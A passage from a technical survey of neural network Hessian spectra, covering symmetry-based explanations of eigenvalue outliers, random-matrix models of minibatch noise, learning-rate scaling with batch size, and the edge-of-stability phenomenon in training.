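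Far less is provable for rectifier networks. With one hidden layer and $k$ units that are active on at least some inputs, Singh and colleagues proved under mild conditions that $G$ has rank at most $k(m_0 + m_L - 1)$. Each active unit adds one zero eigenvalue to the guaranteed count, because its weights can be rescaled along one direction without changing the output. A unit that is never active adds one for each of its weights. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, the bound guarantees only 100 zero eigenvalues out of 79,400 if every unit is active. If half the units are never active, it guarantees 39,750.

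Cross-entropy adds another redundancy, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Arjevani proved that this produces at least one zero eigenvalue per unit in the last hidden layer, whether or not the network is at a critical point. But a few zeros per unit are a small share of the total, because a layer of 1,000 units has a million weights connecting it to another layer of 1,000.

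Depth can also make the non-zero eigenvalues very unequal. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, studied linear networks whose layers share the same non-zero singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches perpendicular directions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions with variance 1, a pair of singular values $s$ and $t$ gives $G$ the eigenvalue

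$$s^{2(L-1)} + s^{2(L-2)}t^2 + \dots + t^{2(L-1)} .$$

With four layers, the eigenvalue is 4 when $s=t=1$ and about 0.06 when $s=t=\tfrac12$, so halving the singular values divides the eigenvalue by 64.

The paper also concludes that at most $q^2$ eigenvalues are non-zero, but this bound is too low in general. A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output has $q = 1$, yet $G$ has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0 for some weights. The paper's count omits pairs in which exactly one singular value is zero.

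### Symmetry and repeated eigenvalues

In an October 2026 paper, Arjevani proposes one mechanism for the bulk, the outliers and the smaller clusters between them. In this account, a trained network lies near a more symmetric configuration, whose Hessian has a large kernel (the space of directions with eigenvalue zero) and many repeated eigenvalues. Moving from that configuration to the actual network breaks the symmetry, and the repeated eigenvalues separate into clusters and outliers.

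The first step is to see that symmetry can force a matrix to have repeated eigenvalues. Let $P$ be a rotation, reflection or permutation of the parameters that leaves the Hessian $H$ unchanged, so that $HP = PH$. If $Hv = \lambda v$, then $H(Pv) = \lambda(Pv)$. Unless $Pv$ is a multiple of $v$, the eigenvalue $\lambda$ has at least two independent eigenvectors. For example, a $3\times3$ matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere stays the same under any permutation of the three coordinates, and its eigenvalues are 2, $-1$ and $-1$. Changing one symmetric pair of entries from 1 to 1.1 moves the largest eigenvalue to 2.07 and splits the repeated one into two nearby values, $-0.97$ and $-1.10$.

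Permuting a network's hidden units or rescaling their weights never changes the loss, but it usually moves the trained weights to a different point, so these symmetries don't constrain the Hessian at the original one. Arjevani instead combines symmetries of the network's derivatives with symmetries of the data. For the two Gaussian clouds centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged. At the minima that the optimiser Adam reached in Arjevani's experiments, exchanging the changes made to the first layer's two columns of weights undoes this swap, so the curvature must be the same before and after the exchange.

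The smallest network in the paper has two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of two rectifier units each. Its 18 parameters include the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. The table gives the spectrum at these minima as Arjevani restores the biases.

| Network | Parameters | Zero eigenvalues | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 12 | 8 | Two equal pairs |
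| Biases in the hidden layers only | 16 | 10 | Three equal pairs |
| One shared output bias added | 17 | 11 | Three equal pairs |
| Full network | 18 | 12 | One equal pair and four single values |

In the network without biases, four of the eight zeros come from rescaling and two from shifting all the logits by the same amount. The last two come from negative second-layer weights whose only effect is to keep a unit switched off, so changing them slightly doesn't change the loss.

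The final bias breaks the symmetry, but Cauchy's interlacing theorem limits how far the eigenvalues can move. Adding one row and one column to a symmetric matrix produces eigenvalues that alternate with the old ones, so one eigenvalue of each pair keeps its value. The other can only rise, and no higher than the next pair. In this network, two of the three pairs split, and the top pair becomes two separate outliers.

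For $C$ Gaussian clouds with random centres, the symmetric configuration replaces those centres with the nearest perpendicular set. Only $2C-1$ eigenvalues then stay away from zero as $C$ grows. With 15 clouds, 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units each, that is 29 out of 1,800. Restoring the random centres splits an eigenvalue repeated $C-1$ times into $C-1$ outliers. This agrees with the explanation that outliers come from class means, which also gives $C-1$ equal eigenvalues when every pair of means forms the same angle, as one would expect if the classes are interchangeable.

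Symmetry also explains why most eigenvalues are near zero before training. The random starting weights have the same distribution for every hidden unit, so the Hessian averaged over random starts has many equal eigenvalues. In a network with two hidden layers of $h$ units, at least $(h-1)^2$ of them are equal, and this shared value shrinks at least as fast as $1/h$. Arjevani proved that for a single random start, the share of eigenvalues near zero approaches 100% as $h$ grows.

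### What the symmetry account adds, and how far it reaches

Arjevani objects to random-matrix explanations because they describe very large matrices, while the same pattern appears in a network with 18 parameters. A random model also doesn't explain what organises the Hessian of a particular trained network. Another objection is that the rank bound fails when data is abundant, but the counts for linear networks hold for any amount of data.

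Outliers can also arise without classes. In one regression problem, the inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and the target is the sum of the positive ones. The network has a single output, yet the number of outliers grows in proportion to $d$. Class structure can therefore cause outliers in classifiers, but it is not the only possible cause. Arjevani also criticises decompositions of $G$ by class for describing a measured spectrum after the fact. That seems too harsh on Papyan, who predicted the sizes of outliers across many networks from class means.

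Symmetry doesn't always put nearly all the eigenvalues at zero. In the regression problem with $d = 10$ and ten units in each of two hidden layers, 120 of the 231 eigenvalues are zero at the minima Arjevani analyses. Away from the minima, at least 90 are zero almost everywhere in the region where all second-layer weights and biases are positive, whatever the loss or data. Every second-layer unit is always active in that region, so the last two layers combine into a linear map with redundant weights. Replacing the rectifier with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, removes these zeros.

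Rectifiers also make zero eigenvalues harder to measure. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, x-w)$, where $x$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For almost every $x$, the second derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so the usual software returns zero however many examples it averages. But the expected loss has a second derivative of 0.40 at $w = 0$, because examples cross the kink as $w$ moves. The software computes $G$ correctly but can miss part of $R$, so some zeros in a measured rectifier spectrum may not be zero eigenvalues of the expected loss's Hessian.

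Whether eigenvalues repeat exactly also depends on the metric in parameter space. A symmetry that doesn't preserve Euclidean lengths still constrains the Hessian, but eigenvalues that are equal under a suitable metric can spread out under the Euclidean one. Arjevani calls this spectral refraction. In a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, the eigenvalues of the last layers formed narrow bands under a suitable metric and broader clusters under the Euclidean one. The choice of metric doesn't change the number of zero eigenvalues.

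The detailed analysis covers rectifier networks with two hidden layers. The paper also analyses a simplified AlexNet with one channel per convolutional layer and no biases or normalisation, trained on the same kind of regression problem. For images of $10\times10$ pixels, only 108 eigenvalues are non-zero at the minima studied, however wide the later layers are. But at these minima all the weights between the first layer and the last are positive, so the later rectifiers never switch off and everything after the first layer acts linearly. An AlexNet trained on photographs wouldn't normally have such weights.

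Arjevani covers graph networks, transformers and a ResNet-18 only in brief outlines. The ResNet-18, trained on MNIST, showed approximate symmetries between classes that became more accurate towards its last layers. Arjevani hasn't yet derived the full spectrum of a network that size from a nearby symmetric one.

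## How do finite data and minibatches distort the spectrum?

A minibatch Hessian usually has a wider bulk and larger outliers than the Hessian of the full training loss at the same weights. The bias in the extreme eigenvalues can be shown without random matrix theory. Let $u$ be the top unit eigenvector of the full Hessian, with eigenvalue $\lambda_1$. The curvature along $u$ averages $\lambda_1$ over random minibatches, and each minibatch Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least its curvature along $u$. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least $\lambda_1$ on average. By the same argument, the smallest eigenvalue is on average no greater than that of the full Hessian. The sum of the eigenvalues is unbiased. Estimating the size of these distortions requires a model of the minibatch noise.

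### A semicircle made of noise

Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, write the minibatch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a noise matrix. Suppose that a typical entry of the Hessian varies from example to example with standard deviation $h$. If one draws $b$ of the $n$ examples without replacement, the noise in that entry has mean zero and variance $h^2(1/b - 1/n)$. If the noise is a Wigner matrix, its eigenvalues form a semicircle with edges at $\pm2\sigma$, where

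$$\sigma = h\sqrt{p\left(\frac1b-\frac1n\right)} .$$

When $b$ is much smaller than $n$, $\sigma$ falls as $1/\sqrt b$, so quadrupling $b$ halves the width. At $b = n$ there is no noise. Dropping the $1/n$ gives the noise relative to the Hessian of the expected loss, and by this measure even the full training set has some noise. With 45,000 training images, this noise is about 19 times as wide for a minibatch of 128 as for the full set.

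If a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 3 and all the others are exactly zero, adding noise with $\sigma = 1$ produces a semicircular bulk from $-2$ to 2, although the true matrix has no bulk. Half of the bulk eigenvalues are negative, so the point would look like a saddle with many descent directions.

### Which eigenvalues survive the noise

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens to the eigenvalue of 3. Their argument is short for a signal $s\,uu^\top$, which has one non-zero eigenvalue $s$ and a unit eigenvector $u$. Let the noise matrix $E$ have eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and let $u_k$ be the component of $u$ along the $k$-th noise eigenvector. If $x$ is an eigenvector of the sum with an eigenvalue $z$ outside the noise spectrum, then

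$$(zI - E)\,x = s\,(u\cdot x)\,u .$$

So $x$ is proportional to $(zI-E)^{-1}u$. Solving for $x$, taking the dot product with $u$ and cancelling $u\cdot x$ leaves

$$\frac1s = \sum_{k=1}^p \frac{u_k^2}{z-\lambda_k} .$$

If the noise eigenvectors point in random directions relative to $u$, each $u_k^2$ is about $1/p$, and the right-hand side becomes the Stieltjes transform $g(z)$ of the noise. For a semicircle $z = 1/g + \sigma^2 g$, and setting $g = 1/s$ gives

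$$z = s + \frac{\sigma^2}{s}.$$

The threshold comes from the range of $g$. As $z$ moves from the edge $2\sigma$ to infinity, $g(z)$ falls from $1/\sigma$ to zero, so $g(z) = 1/s$ has a solution only when $s > \sigma$. A weaker signal produces no outlier, and the largest eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk. Above the threshold, the formula for $x$ also gives the squared overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and the true eigenvector, $1-\sigma^2/s^2$.

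| Noise $\sigma$ | Edge of the bulk | Where $s = 3$ appears | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.33 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 6 | At the edge | 0 |

If $\sigma = 1$ at a minibatch size of 900, the lower two rows correspond to sizes of 225 and 100. In the middle row, the true eigenvalue lies within the range of the noise but still produces an outlier beyond it. Noise makes up 44% of the squared length of that outlier's eigenvector, so an outlier can be easy to see even when its direction is unreliable. Negative signals behave symmetrically, producing an outlier below the bulk when $s < -\sigma$.

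### Sample covariance noise

Sample covariance noise is a closer model for $G$ than Wigner noise, because $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. The threshold is usually called the BBP threshold, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found the transition for sample covariance matrices in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*.

Suppose that gradients have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is $\ell > 1$. From $b$ examples, with $\alpha = p/b$, noise alone gives a bulk with its upper edge at $(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$. An outlier appears above that edge if $\ell > 1+\sqrt\alpha$, the threshold in *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008). Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give its position and the squared overlap of its eigenvector with the true one:

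$$\ell\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\ell-1}\right),\qquad \frac{1-\alpha/(\ell-1)^2}{1+\alpha/(\ell-1)} .$$

For $\ell = 5$ and four examples per parameter, the outlier is at 5.3 and the overlap is 0.93. With four parameters per example, the outlier is at 10, just above a bulk that ends at 9, and the overlap falls to 0.375. At 16 parameters per example, the outlier disappears.

The same formula applies to the earlier simulation of a one-layer classifier on ten Gaussian clouds. Points typically lie 10 units from their cloud's centre in 1,000 dimensions, so the noise variance is $10^2/1000 = 0.1$ per direction. If the centres are perpendicular, each adds another 0.1 along its own direction, because it is 1 unit from the origin and a tenth of the points belong to it. So $\ell = 2$ in units of the noise variance, and outliers appear before training only if there are more than 1,000 examples. With 4,000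 examples, the outliers are at 2.5, the bulk ends at 2.25 and the overlap is 0.6.

Such calculations can still describe the bulk after training, even though the trained weights depend on the same examples that enter the Hessian. Montanari and Wang proved that, for the two-layer networks they studied, the bulk of the Hessian's dominant, block-diagonal part follows a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law along the path of gradient descent. The dependence leaves this bulk unchanged and only adds outliers.

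### Minibatch Hessians of a real network

Granziol and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-100. On minibatches of 128 examples, the largest eigenvalues were clearly larger and the bulk clearly wider than on the full training set. To predict the largest minibatch eigenvalue throughout training, they measured the largest eigenvalue on the full data and the variance of the Hessian across examples, so they had no parameters to fit.

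The variance grew slowly at first, then very fast once the learning rate began to fall around epoch 161, and the minibatch eigenvalue pulled away from the full-data one as predicted. Both noise models came within one standard deviation of the average over ten minibatches. The covariance version, applied to $G$, fitted better. (Its printed threshold and edge are non-standard, however. With 15.3 million parameters and 128 examples, the printed edge is nearly twice the correct one.)

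One standard deviation is a wide margin here because the largest eigenvalue varied a lot between minibatches. The paper gives an expected finite-size error of about 30% at $b = 128$. It tests the eigenvalue predictions only at this minibatch size, so the test is better evidence for the size of the effect than for its dependence on $b$.

The Wigner version also relies on assumptions that the network probably violates. The noise entries must depend on one another only weakly, every row of the noise matrix must have about the same total variance, and the full Hessian must have low rank. $p$, $b$ and $n$ must also be large, with $p(1/b-1/n)$ held fixed. The equal-variance condition looks doubtful for VGG-16, since the rows of its Hessian that Granziol sampled had visibly different distributions.

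Granziol and colleagues justify the low-rank condition by arguing that the number of units and classes limits the Hessian's rank, whatever the number of examples. For VGG-16 with ten classes, at most 577,600 of 16 million eigenvalues would be non-zero. But if that bound is right, it also applies to minibatch Hessians. The noise is the difference between two such matrices, so at least 92% of its eigenvalues would be exactly zero, and its spectrum couldn't be a semicircle.

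They also tested the effect of noise in the training set by using random flips and crops to increase the number of training images by up to a factor of 100. The extreme eigenvalues shrank only slightly, and the rest of the spectrum kept its shape. The full-data Hessian may therefore be close to the Hessian of the expected loss. But altered copies of the same images are far from independent, so the experiment can easily understate the difference between the two Hessians.

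The effects above come from the minibatch used to *measure* the Hessian. The minibatch used in training has a separate effect, because it changes which weights the network reaches. Meterez and colleagues found that the power-law exponent stayed the same when they varied the training minibatch size, but this isn't evidence against the noise model because they measured every spectrum on millions of tokens. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) separates the two effects. One experiment varies the minibatch size at fixed weights, and another trains from the start with each size.

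### From eigenvalues to learning rates

To second order, a gradient step lowers the loss on its own minibatch if $\eta < 2/\lambda'$, where $\lambda'$ is the largest eigenvalue of that minibatch's Hessian. Granziol and colleagues substitute $\lambda' = s + \sigma^2/s$. They argue that the second term dominates for small minibatches, and since it is proportional to $1/b$, the largest usable learning rate is proportional to $b$. Once $b$ is large enough for $s$ to dominate, larger minibatches no longer allow a higher rate.

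That derivation has a gap, because the formula holds only for $s > \sigma$, where the second term, $\sigma^2/s$, is smaller than $s$ and so can't dominate. When $\sigma$ exceeds $s$, the largest eigenvalue is $2\sigma$, which falls only as $1/\sqrt b$. Under Wigner noise, doubling the minibatch size can therefore raise the limit on the learning rate by at most 41%.

When there are many more parameters than examples, the covariance formula does give a linear rule. For $\ell = 101$, doubling the minibatch lowers $\alpha$ from 2,000 to 1,000 and moves the outlier from 2,121 to 1,111, nearly halving it. Even without an outlier, the edge $(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$ is close to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large, so it is almost proportional to $1/b$.

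The linear rule worked over a wide range. For VGG-16 without batch normalisation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the highest learning rate at which the network trained with $b = 128$ was 0.01. Scaling this rate in proportion to $b$ kept accuracy stable for smaller minibatches and moderately larger ones. Accuracy dropped a little at 1,024 and more at 2,048, and at 4,096 the network didn't train. Scaling the rate with $\sqrt b$ failed for small minibatches, where it gives a higher rate than the linear rule. The linear rule also worked, up to a threshold, with batch normalisation and weight decay, and for a wide residual network on two datasets.

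Training at twice the maximum learning rate lowered the loss faster at first but later diverged. This would happen if the variance of the Hessian grew during training, and it is a reason to start with a high learning rate and reduce it later.

The success of the linear rule doesn't show that curvature is the cause, because Smith and Le had already derived linear scaling from the size of the gradient noise. Granziol and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that the gradient-noise argument doesn't justify holding that noise constant or determine which learning rate to start from.

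For Adam, they propose that the maximum learning rate grows as $\sqrt b$ rather than linearly. They suppose that Adam's preconditioner tracks the few sharpest directions well but is far too small for some of the many directions at the edge of the bulk. Steps along those directions then become too long, so the edge of the bulk limits the learning rate. The edge of Wigner noise falls as $1/\sqrt b$, which gives the square-root rule. The argument requires small damping (a constant that Adam adds to its preconditioner). For very small minibatches, they expect the outliers to limit the learning rate instead and the linear rule to return.

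On the same VGG-16, Adam trained stably at a learning rate of 0.0004 with $b = 128$. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of $b$ gave nearly the same training and validation curves down to $b = 16$, with slight instability at $b = 8$. With linear scaling, training diverged when the minibatch size doubled, and at smaller sizes the test error rose from about 38% to as much as 42.7%.

The evidence for the supposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the rule. With damping set to 1, the highest stable learning rates were 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.12 for Adam. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that Adam had learned the sharp directions. But both optimizers used momentum of 0.9, which carries over part of earlier steps, and the experiments used PyTorch, where gradient descent by default sums past gradients while Adam averages them. This difference makes gradient descent's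 steps about ten times longer at the same nominal learning rate, which could by itself explain most of the gap.

Neither noise model produces both scaling rules. Wigner noise gives at most square-root scaling for both gradient descent and Adam, and covariance noise with few examples gives roughly linear scaling for both. A combined model would fit the experiments if it used covariance noise for the outliers, which come mainly from $G$, and Wigner noise for the bulk, which came mostly from $R$ in Papyan's network. Granziol and colleagues don't derive such a model.

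### How much depends on an exact semicircle?

The shape of the noise spectrum matters very little when the signal is strong. Suppose the noise eigenvalues are spread uniformly, with the same variance as a semicircle with $\sigma = 1$. Solving $g(z) = 1/s$ for $s = 3$ puts the outlier at 3.326, compared with 3.333 for the semicircle, and the squared overlap is 0.90 rather than 0.89.

The threshold is much more sensitive to the shape of the noise spectrum near its edge. If the noise eigenvalues are uniformly distributed, there is no threshold, and every positive signal produces an outlier, although a weak signal's outlier is extremely close to the bulk. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi showed that whether there is a threshold depends on the eigenvalue density at the edge. If the density falls to zero as a positive power of the distance from the edge, as a semicircle's does, the threshold is above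 zero. We therefore can't infer from a measured spectrum how weak a signal the noise would hide unless we know the shape of the noise spectrum near its edge.

Even for Wigner noise, the theory predicts an outlier's average position more reliably than its scatter. *The largest eigenvalues of finite rank deformation of large Wigner matrices* (2007) proves that the fluctuations of a large outlier depend on the distribution of the noise entries when the signal is confined to a single coordinate. The error in an outlier estimated from one minibatch can therefore depend on more than $\sigma$.

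The minibatch model of Baskerville and colleagues, which doesn't require a semicircle, also covers the dependence on $b$. If the true Hessian has a small bulk of its own, large outliers follow

$$s + \frac{m}{b^{\gamma}} + \frac{v}{b^{2\gamma}}\left(\frac1s + \frac{c}{s^2}\right),$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the noise eigenvalues before scaling, and $c$ reflects the bulk of the true Hessian. Averaging independent examples suggests $\gamma = \tfrac12$. With $m = c = 0$, this is the Wigner formula again.

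Their fits were a harder test than the one at $b = 128$ because a single set of constants had to cover every minibatch size, but they were also easier to satisfy because each had nine adjustable numbers. For VGG-16 late in training, the parameter-free prediction at $b = 128$ stayed within its wide error band, while the flexible formula failed. Agreement at one minibatch size evidently does not guarantee that the dependence on $b$ is right.

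The fitted exponents are another reason for caution about the square-root rule for Adam. Baskerville and colleagues report that the best $\gamma$ was generally not $\tfrac12$, and that it seemed to change during training for the residual network, where the fits were most reliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they say that $\tfrac12$ gives roughly the best fit. The rule holds for any shape of the bulk as long as its width is proportional to $1/\sqrt b$, so it would fail if the exponent were different.

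## How does the largest eigenvalue limit the learning rate?

The learning-rate rules for minibatches start from a limit of $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds this limit. Yet networks often train at or slightly above the limit for most of a run, and their loss keeps falling.

### The limit on a quadratic

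Let $x$ be the distance from the minimum of a quadratic loss along one eigenvector. The gradient in that direction is $\lambda x$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\lambda x_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t .$$

For a positive eigenvalue, the error shrinks as long as $\eta\lambda < 2$. Above that, the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ is less than $-1$, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

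*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. The limit on the learning rate is $2/20 = 0.1$, and the table shows one learning rate below it and one above.

| Learning rate | Factor for $\lambda = 20$ | Error left after 20 steps | Factor for $\lambda = 1$ | Error left after 20 steps |
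|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 1.2% | 0.91 | 15% |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 3,800% | 0.89 | 10% |

The higher rate reduces the error faster in the small-eigenvalue direction, but a single eigenvalue above $2/\eta$ makes the whole run diverge. Large outliers therefore lower the limit on the learning rate, which slows progress in directions with small eigenvalues. Even at this limit, the error in a direction whose eigenvalue is 1,000 times smaller than the largest shrinks by only 0.2% per step. A negative eigenvalue gives a factor above 1 at every learning rate, so on a quadratic, the run diverges in that direction whatever $\eta$ is.

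Momentum adds $\beta$ times the previous step to each new one. Standard momentum raises the largest stable eigenvalue from $2/\eta$ to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ for $\beta = 0.9$. Nesterov's variant lowers it to about $1.36/\eta$ for the same $\beta$.

### Training reaches the limit and stays there

Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the sharpness. The sharpness kept rising while it was below $2/\eta$, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. In one run, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta = 0.01$. When the sharpness passed $2/\eta = 200$, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped.

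The run would then have diverged on a true quadratic, but the loss started falling again, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues found this regime, called the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation, and in a small transformer.

The learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. When $\eta$ was lowered from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. Meterez and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their language model.

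Staying below the edge can take many more training steps. For a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, the sharpness would rise from about 6 to 2,228 if the steps were infinitesimally small. Staying below the edge throughout would therefore require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training with $\eta = 0.16$, for which the edge is at 12.5, took 329 steps. Training was also slower when the learning rate was reset to $1/\lambda$ at every step, as classical advice recommends, than when it was kept at its initial value.

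Progressive sharpening is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because confident predictions shrink $G$.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same model on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers that combine past gradients in different ways, using minibatches of 4,096 and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to about 1. They rescaled each learning rate by the total weight that its optimiser gives to a gradient over time, which is 10 for standard momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. The sharpness curves of all ten optimisers then nearly coincided until each approached its own edge of stability. Sharpening therefore seems to depend on the network and data, while the optimiser and learning rate determine where it stops.

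Lee and Lee also object that sharpening doesn't always happen, because at their lowest learning rates the sharpness fell and never rose. But every run had 200,000 steps, so a run with a tiny learning rate covered only the beginning of the training path. Cohen and colleagues also saw the sharpness dip briefly at the beginning, but it then rose.

### Why training doesn't diverge

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains the edge of stability using the third derivatives of the loss. Let $x$ now be the displacement along the top eigenvector and $S$ the sharpness. The displacement adds about $\tfrac12 Sx^2$ to the loss. Because $S$ depends on the weights, the gradient of this term includes $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$, so a descent step pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, more strongly when the oscillation is larger.

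With $y = S - 2/\eta$ for the distance from the edge, the two quantities follow approximately

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

Here $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ now stands for $|\nabla S|^2$, which measures the strength of the correction. The equations produce a cycle:

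1. While $x$ is tiny, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. Once it passes $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows exponentially. At $\eta = 0.01$ and a sharpness of 210, it grows by 10% per step, or a thousandfold in about 72 steps.
3. Once $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness is back below $2/\eta$, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

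The two-parameter network with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ shows the correction without the sharpening. At its minima, the non-zero eigenvalue is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the limit is 4, and the starting point $(2, 0.51)$ is next to a minimum with sharpness 4.25. Each step multiplies $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2e^2$, where $e = w_1w_2 - 1$ is the error. The oscillation therefore brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness of the nearby minima. The error switches sign at every step, grows from 0.02 to about 0.2, and then shrinks toward zero near a minimum with sharpness 3.8.

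Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge stays close to the path of an algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. The loss can keep falling because this constraint blocks only a few directions. Their equations closely predicted the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, all trained with squared loss. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled at the predicted size.

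The theory assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the edge of stability, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rise to about $2/\eta$. The dynamics looked much more chaotic when several eigenvalues were unstable. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) instead models the training path averaged over the oscillations. Its predictions match the long-term paths of small networks but are less accurate at high learning rates, and the method may not work for ReLU networks.

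The edge also affects which examples a network learns first. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks, copied the run when it reached the edge, and halved the copy's learning rate to move it away from the edge. They compared the runs at equal values of learning rate times number of steps. At the edge, the loss fell faster on artificially exaggerated and mislabelled images, but more slowly on typical images and those near the class boundary. The exaggerated images lost most of this advantage when the researchers shifted them in random directions instead of a common one. The trade-off was weaker with more classes, so it may matter little for a task like language modelling.

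### Adaptive optimisers

If Adam's preconditioner $P$ were fixed, the change of variables $u = P^{1/2}w$ would turn its steps into ordinary gradient descent with momentum, with the Hessian

$$P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of this preconditioned Hessian, rather than the raw sharpness, determines stability. Because Adam averages past gradients instead of summing them, its upper limit for stability is $(2+2\beta_1)/\big((1-\beta_1)\eta\big)$, where $\beta_1$ is Adam's momentum setting. For the common choice $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the limit is $38/\eta$.

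Adam changes $P$ at every step, so a limit derived for fixed $P$ might not apply. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that the limit still describes full-batch training, where the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian usually settles near $38/\eta$.

### Minibatches add a second limit

With small minibatches, the sharpness tends to stay below $2/\eta$, and the learning rate alone isn't enough to predict its level. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* proposes that batch sharpness settles at $2/\eta$ instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches.

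*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) presents measurements at three minibatch sizes as support, but they are mixed. The predicted value was the edge, $2/\eta = 200$. With minibatches of 100, the ordinary sharpness (about 200) was closer to it than the batch sharpness (about 183).

A single direction is enough to show how minibatch noise limits the learning rate. Suppose that the curvature has mean $h$ and varies between minibatches with variance $v/b$. The average squared distance from the minimum is then multiplied at each step by

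$$(1-\eta h)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 v}{b},$$

apart from a constant added by noise in the gradient. This factor is below 1 when

$$\eta < \frac{2h}{h^2 + v/b} .$$

For large minibatches, the limit is the familiar $2/h$. For small ones, it is about $2hb/v$, so halving the minibatch has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The limit switches from one form to the other around $b = v/h^2$. The table uses $h = 1$ and $v = 1000$, and its last two columns show what happens at twice the limit.

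| Minibatch size $b$ | Limit on $\eta$ | Growth of the squared distance per step | Growth over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.8% | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 0.02 | 8% | 45-fold |
| 1,000 | 1 | 400% | about $10^{35}$-fold |

Meterez and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the same result for many directions. The upper limit on $\eta$ is $2/\lambda_1$, and the upper limit on $\eta/b$ depends on how much the minibatch Hessians vary. They call training near the first limit the deterministic edge of stability, and training near the second the stochastic edge.

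However, the average squared distance can overstate the risk of divergence. In an example from the same paper, the curvature is 1 or 3 with equal probability and $\eta = 1$, so each step multiplies the distance by 0 or $-2$. The average squared distance doubles at every step, yet almost every run soon reaches zero and stays there.

### Do language models train at the edge?

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports progressive sharpening and edge-of-stability behaviour in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, the largest tested so far. It uses a substitute for the sharpness that takes less compute to calculate. Two other projects tested stability directly, and their results conflict for small minibatches.

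In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. An earlier version of the work went up to 1.7 billion, according to Meterez and colleagues. At each checkpoint, Cai and colleagues froze Adam's preconditioner and replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation. They then simulated training on that approximation at several learning rates, using the same sequence of minibatches each time. They classified training as at the edge of stability if the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

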